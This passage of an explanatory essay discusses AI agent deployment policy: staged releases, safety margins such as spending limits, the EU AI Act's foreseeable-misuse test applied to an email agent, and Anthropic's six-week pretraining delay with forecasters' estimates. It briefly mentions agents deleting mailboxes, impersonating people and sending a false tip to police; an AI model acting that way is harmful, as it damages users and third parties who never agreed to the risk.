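The company will almost certainly see the more common failure by the end of the limited release. If it notices and stops there, the failure will harm about ten people instead of 10,000. The company probably won't see the rarer failure in either small stage. A useful product might justify ten lost mailboxes, but not ten releases of a dangerous virus.

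Early users are exposed to the failures that provide this information, and may not know it. The company also has to notice a failure before it expands to more customers. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip to the Philadelphia police, so a company that expanded every two weeks could have reached all its customers before learning of a similar problem. Monitoring also costs money, and may require the company to read customers' private conversations.

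Safety margins help with failures that neither tests nor early users reveal. An owner can limit an agent's spending to an amount the firm could afford to lose, or have the email service keep deleted messages for 30 days. These measures work whether the cause is a misunderstanding, an attack or something nobody has thought of. However, they make the agent slower and less useful. They are also hardest to design for the most serious harms, because harms such as the theft of a secret can't be undone.

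Staged release with generous margins seems better than a long ban for ordinary uses where harm would be limited and reversible. Nageswaran's rule is more convincing where one failure could do permanent damage to people who never agreed to the risk. An agent may belong in either group depending on its permissions, so the decision should be made for each use rather than for "agents" in general.

### What the law expects companies to foresee

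The European Union's AI Act requires companies to look for hazards they could reasonably have foreseen. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Unlike ISO 21448, the definition does not exclude deliberate abuse.

Once the duties for high-risk systems take effect, Article 9 of the EU AI Act will require providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks from a system's intended use. They must also assess the risks of foreseeable misuse, consider the findings of monitoring after release, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate information. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models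 have separate duties to assess "systemic risks", which the Act defines partly by actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to the public.

An email agent would not normally count as high-risk, but the mailbox example shows how the test works. The developer's failure to read the forum post about deleted mailboxes would be a poor defence, because the test is what a reasonable provider would have foreseen, not what this one knew. Deletion was also already on the developer's own list. The lost backup is a harder case. The definition explicitly covers interaction with other systems, and a developer who read both manuals could have seen the danger, but a court would have to decide whether a reasonable developer would check its agent against every backup service on the market.

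This test gives companies less reason to avoid looking for problems, since ignorance is no excuse if others could have found them. It also becomes stricter as people publish more. A company that releases an agent today can hardly say that impersonation was unforeseeable, because *Agents of Chaos* describes it in detail. However, judges will apply the test with hindsight. It also helps little with real unknown unknowns, except through the duty to keep monitoring.

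### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, as a precaution. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Anthropic had decided that these models required better alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The previous month, METR's reviewers had attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited abilities, an argument that weakens with each stronger model.

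The delay is not a pause in AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build it safely.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the delay to have little effect on the pace of AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that their model predicts it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so training can presumably use any improvements found before it starts.

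Lifland expects more from a "waiting period", during which a company may not use a new model to help develop stronger ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment. If it stayed in force as AI automated more of AI research, AI that matches the best human AI researchers would arrive about two weeks later, according to the forecasting model. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation would delay it by about two months. These figures are medians from wide distributions, and they depend on the forecasters' assumptions about how much AI will speed up its own development.

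Two or three days is a fair estimate of how much the delay slows AI down, but Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment before training, and the people doing that work still get six weeks. Whether that time is well spent depends on what they fix, which the forecast does not cover. Amodei also calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a delay can set one company back and still hardly change when dangerous systems arrive.

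Lifland would prefer companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so one country could not do it alone. Amodei also mentions international coordination, but puts more weight on careful choices by developers and on domestic law. His approach could work if a year or two of extra care is enough to learn how to build such systems safely, but a series of six-week delays will not provide enough time if it takes ten years.
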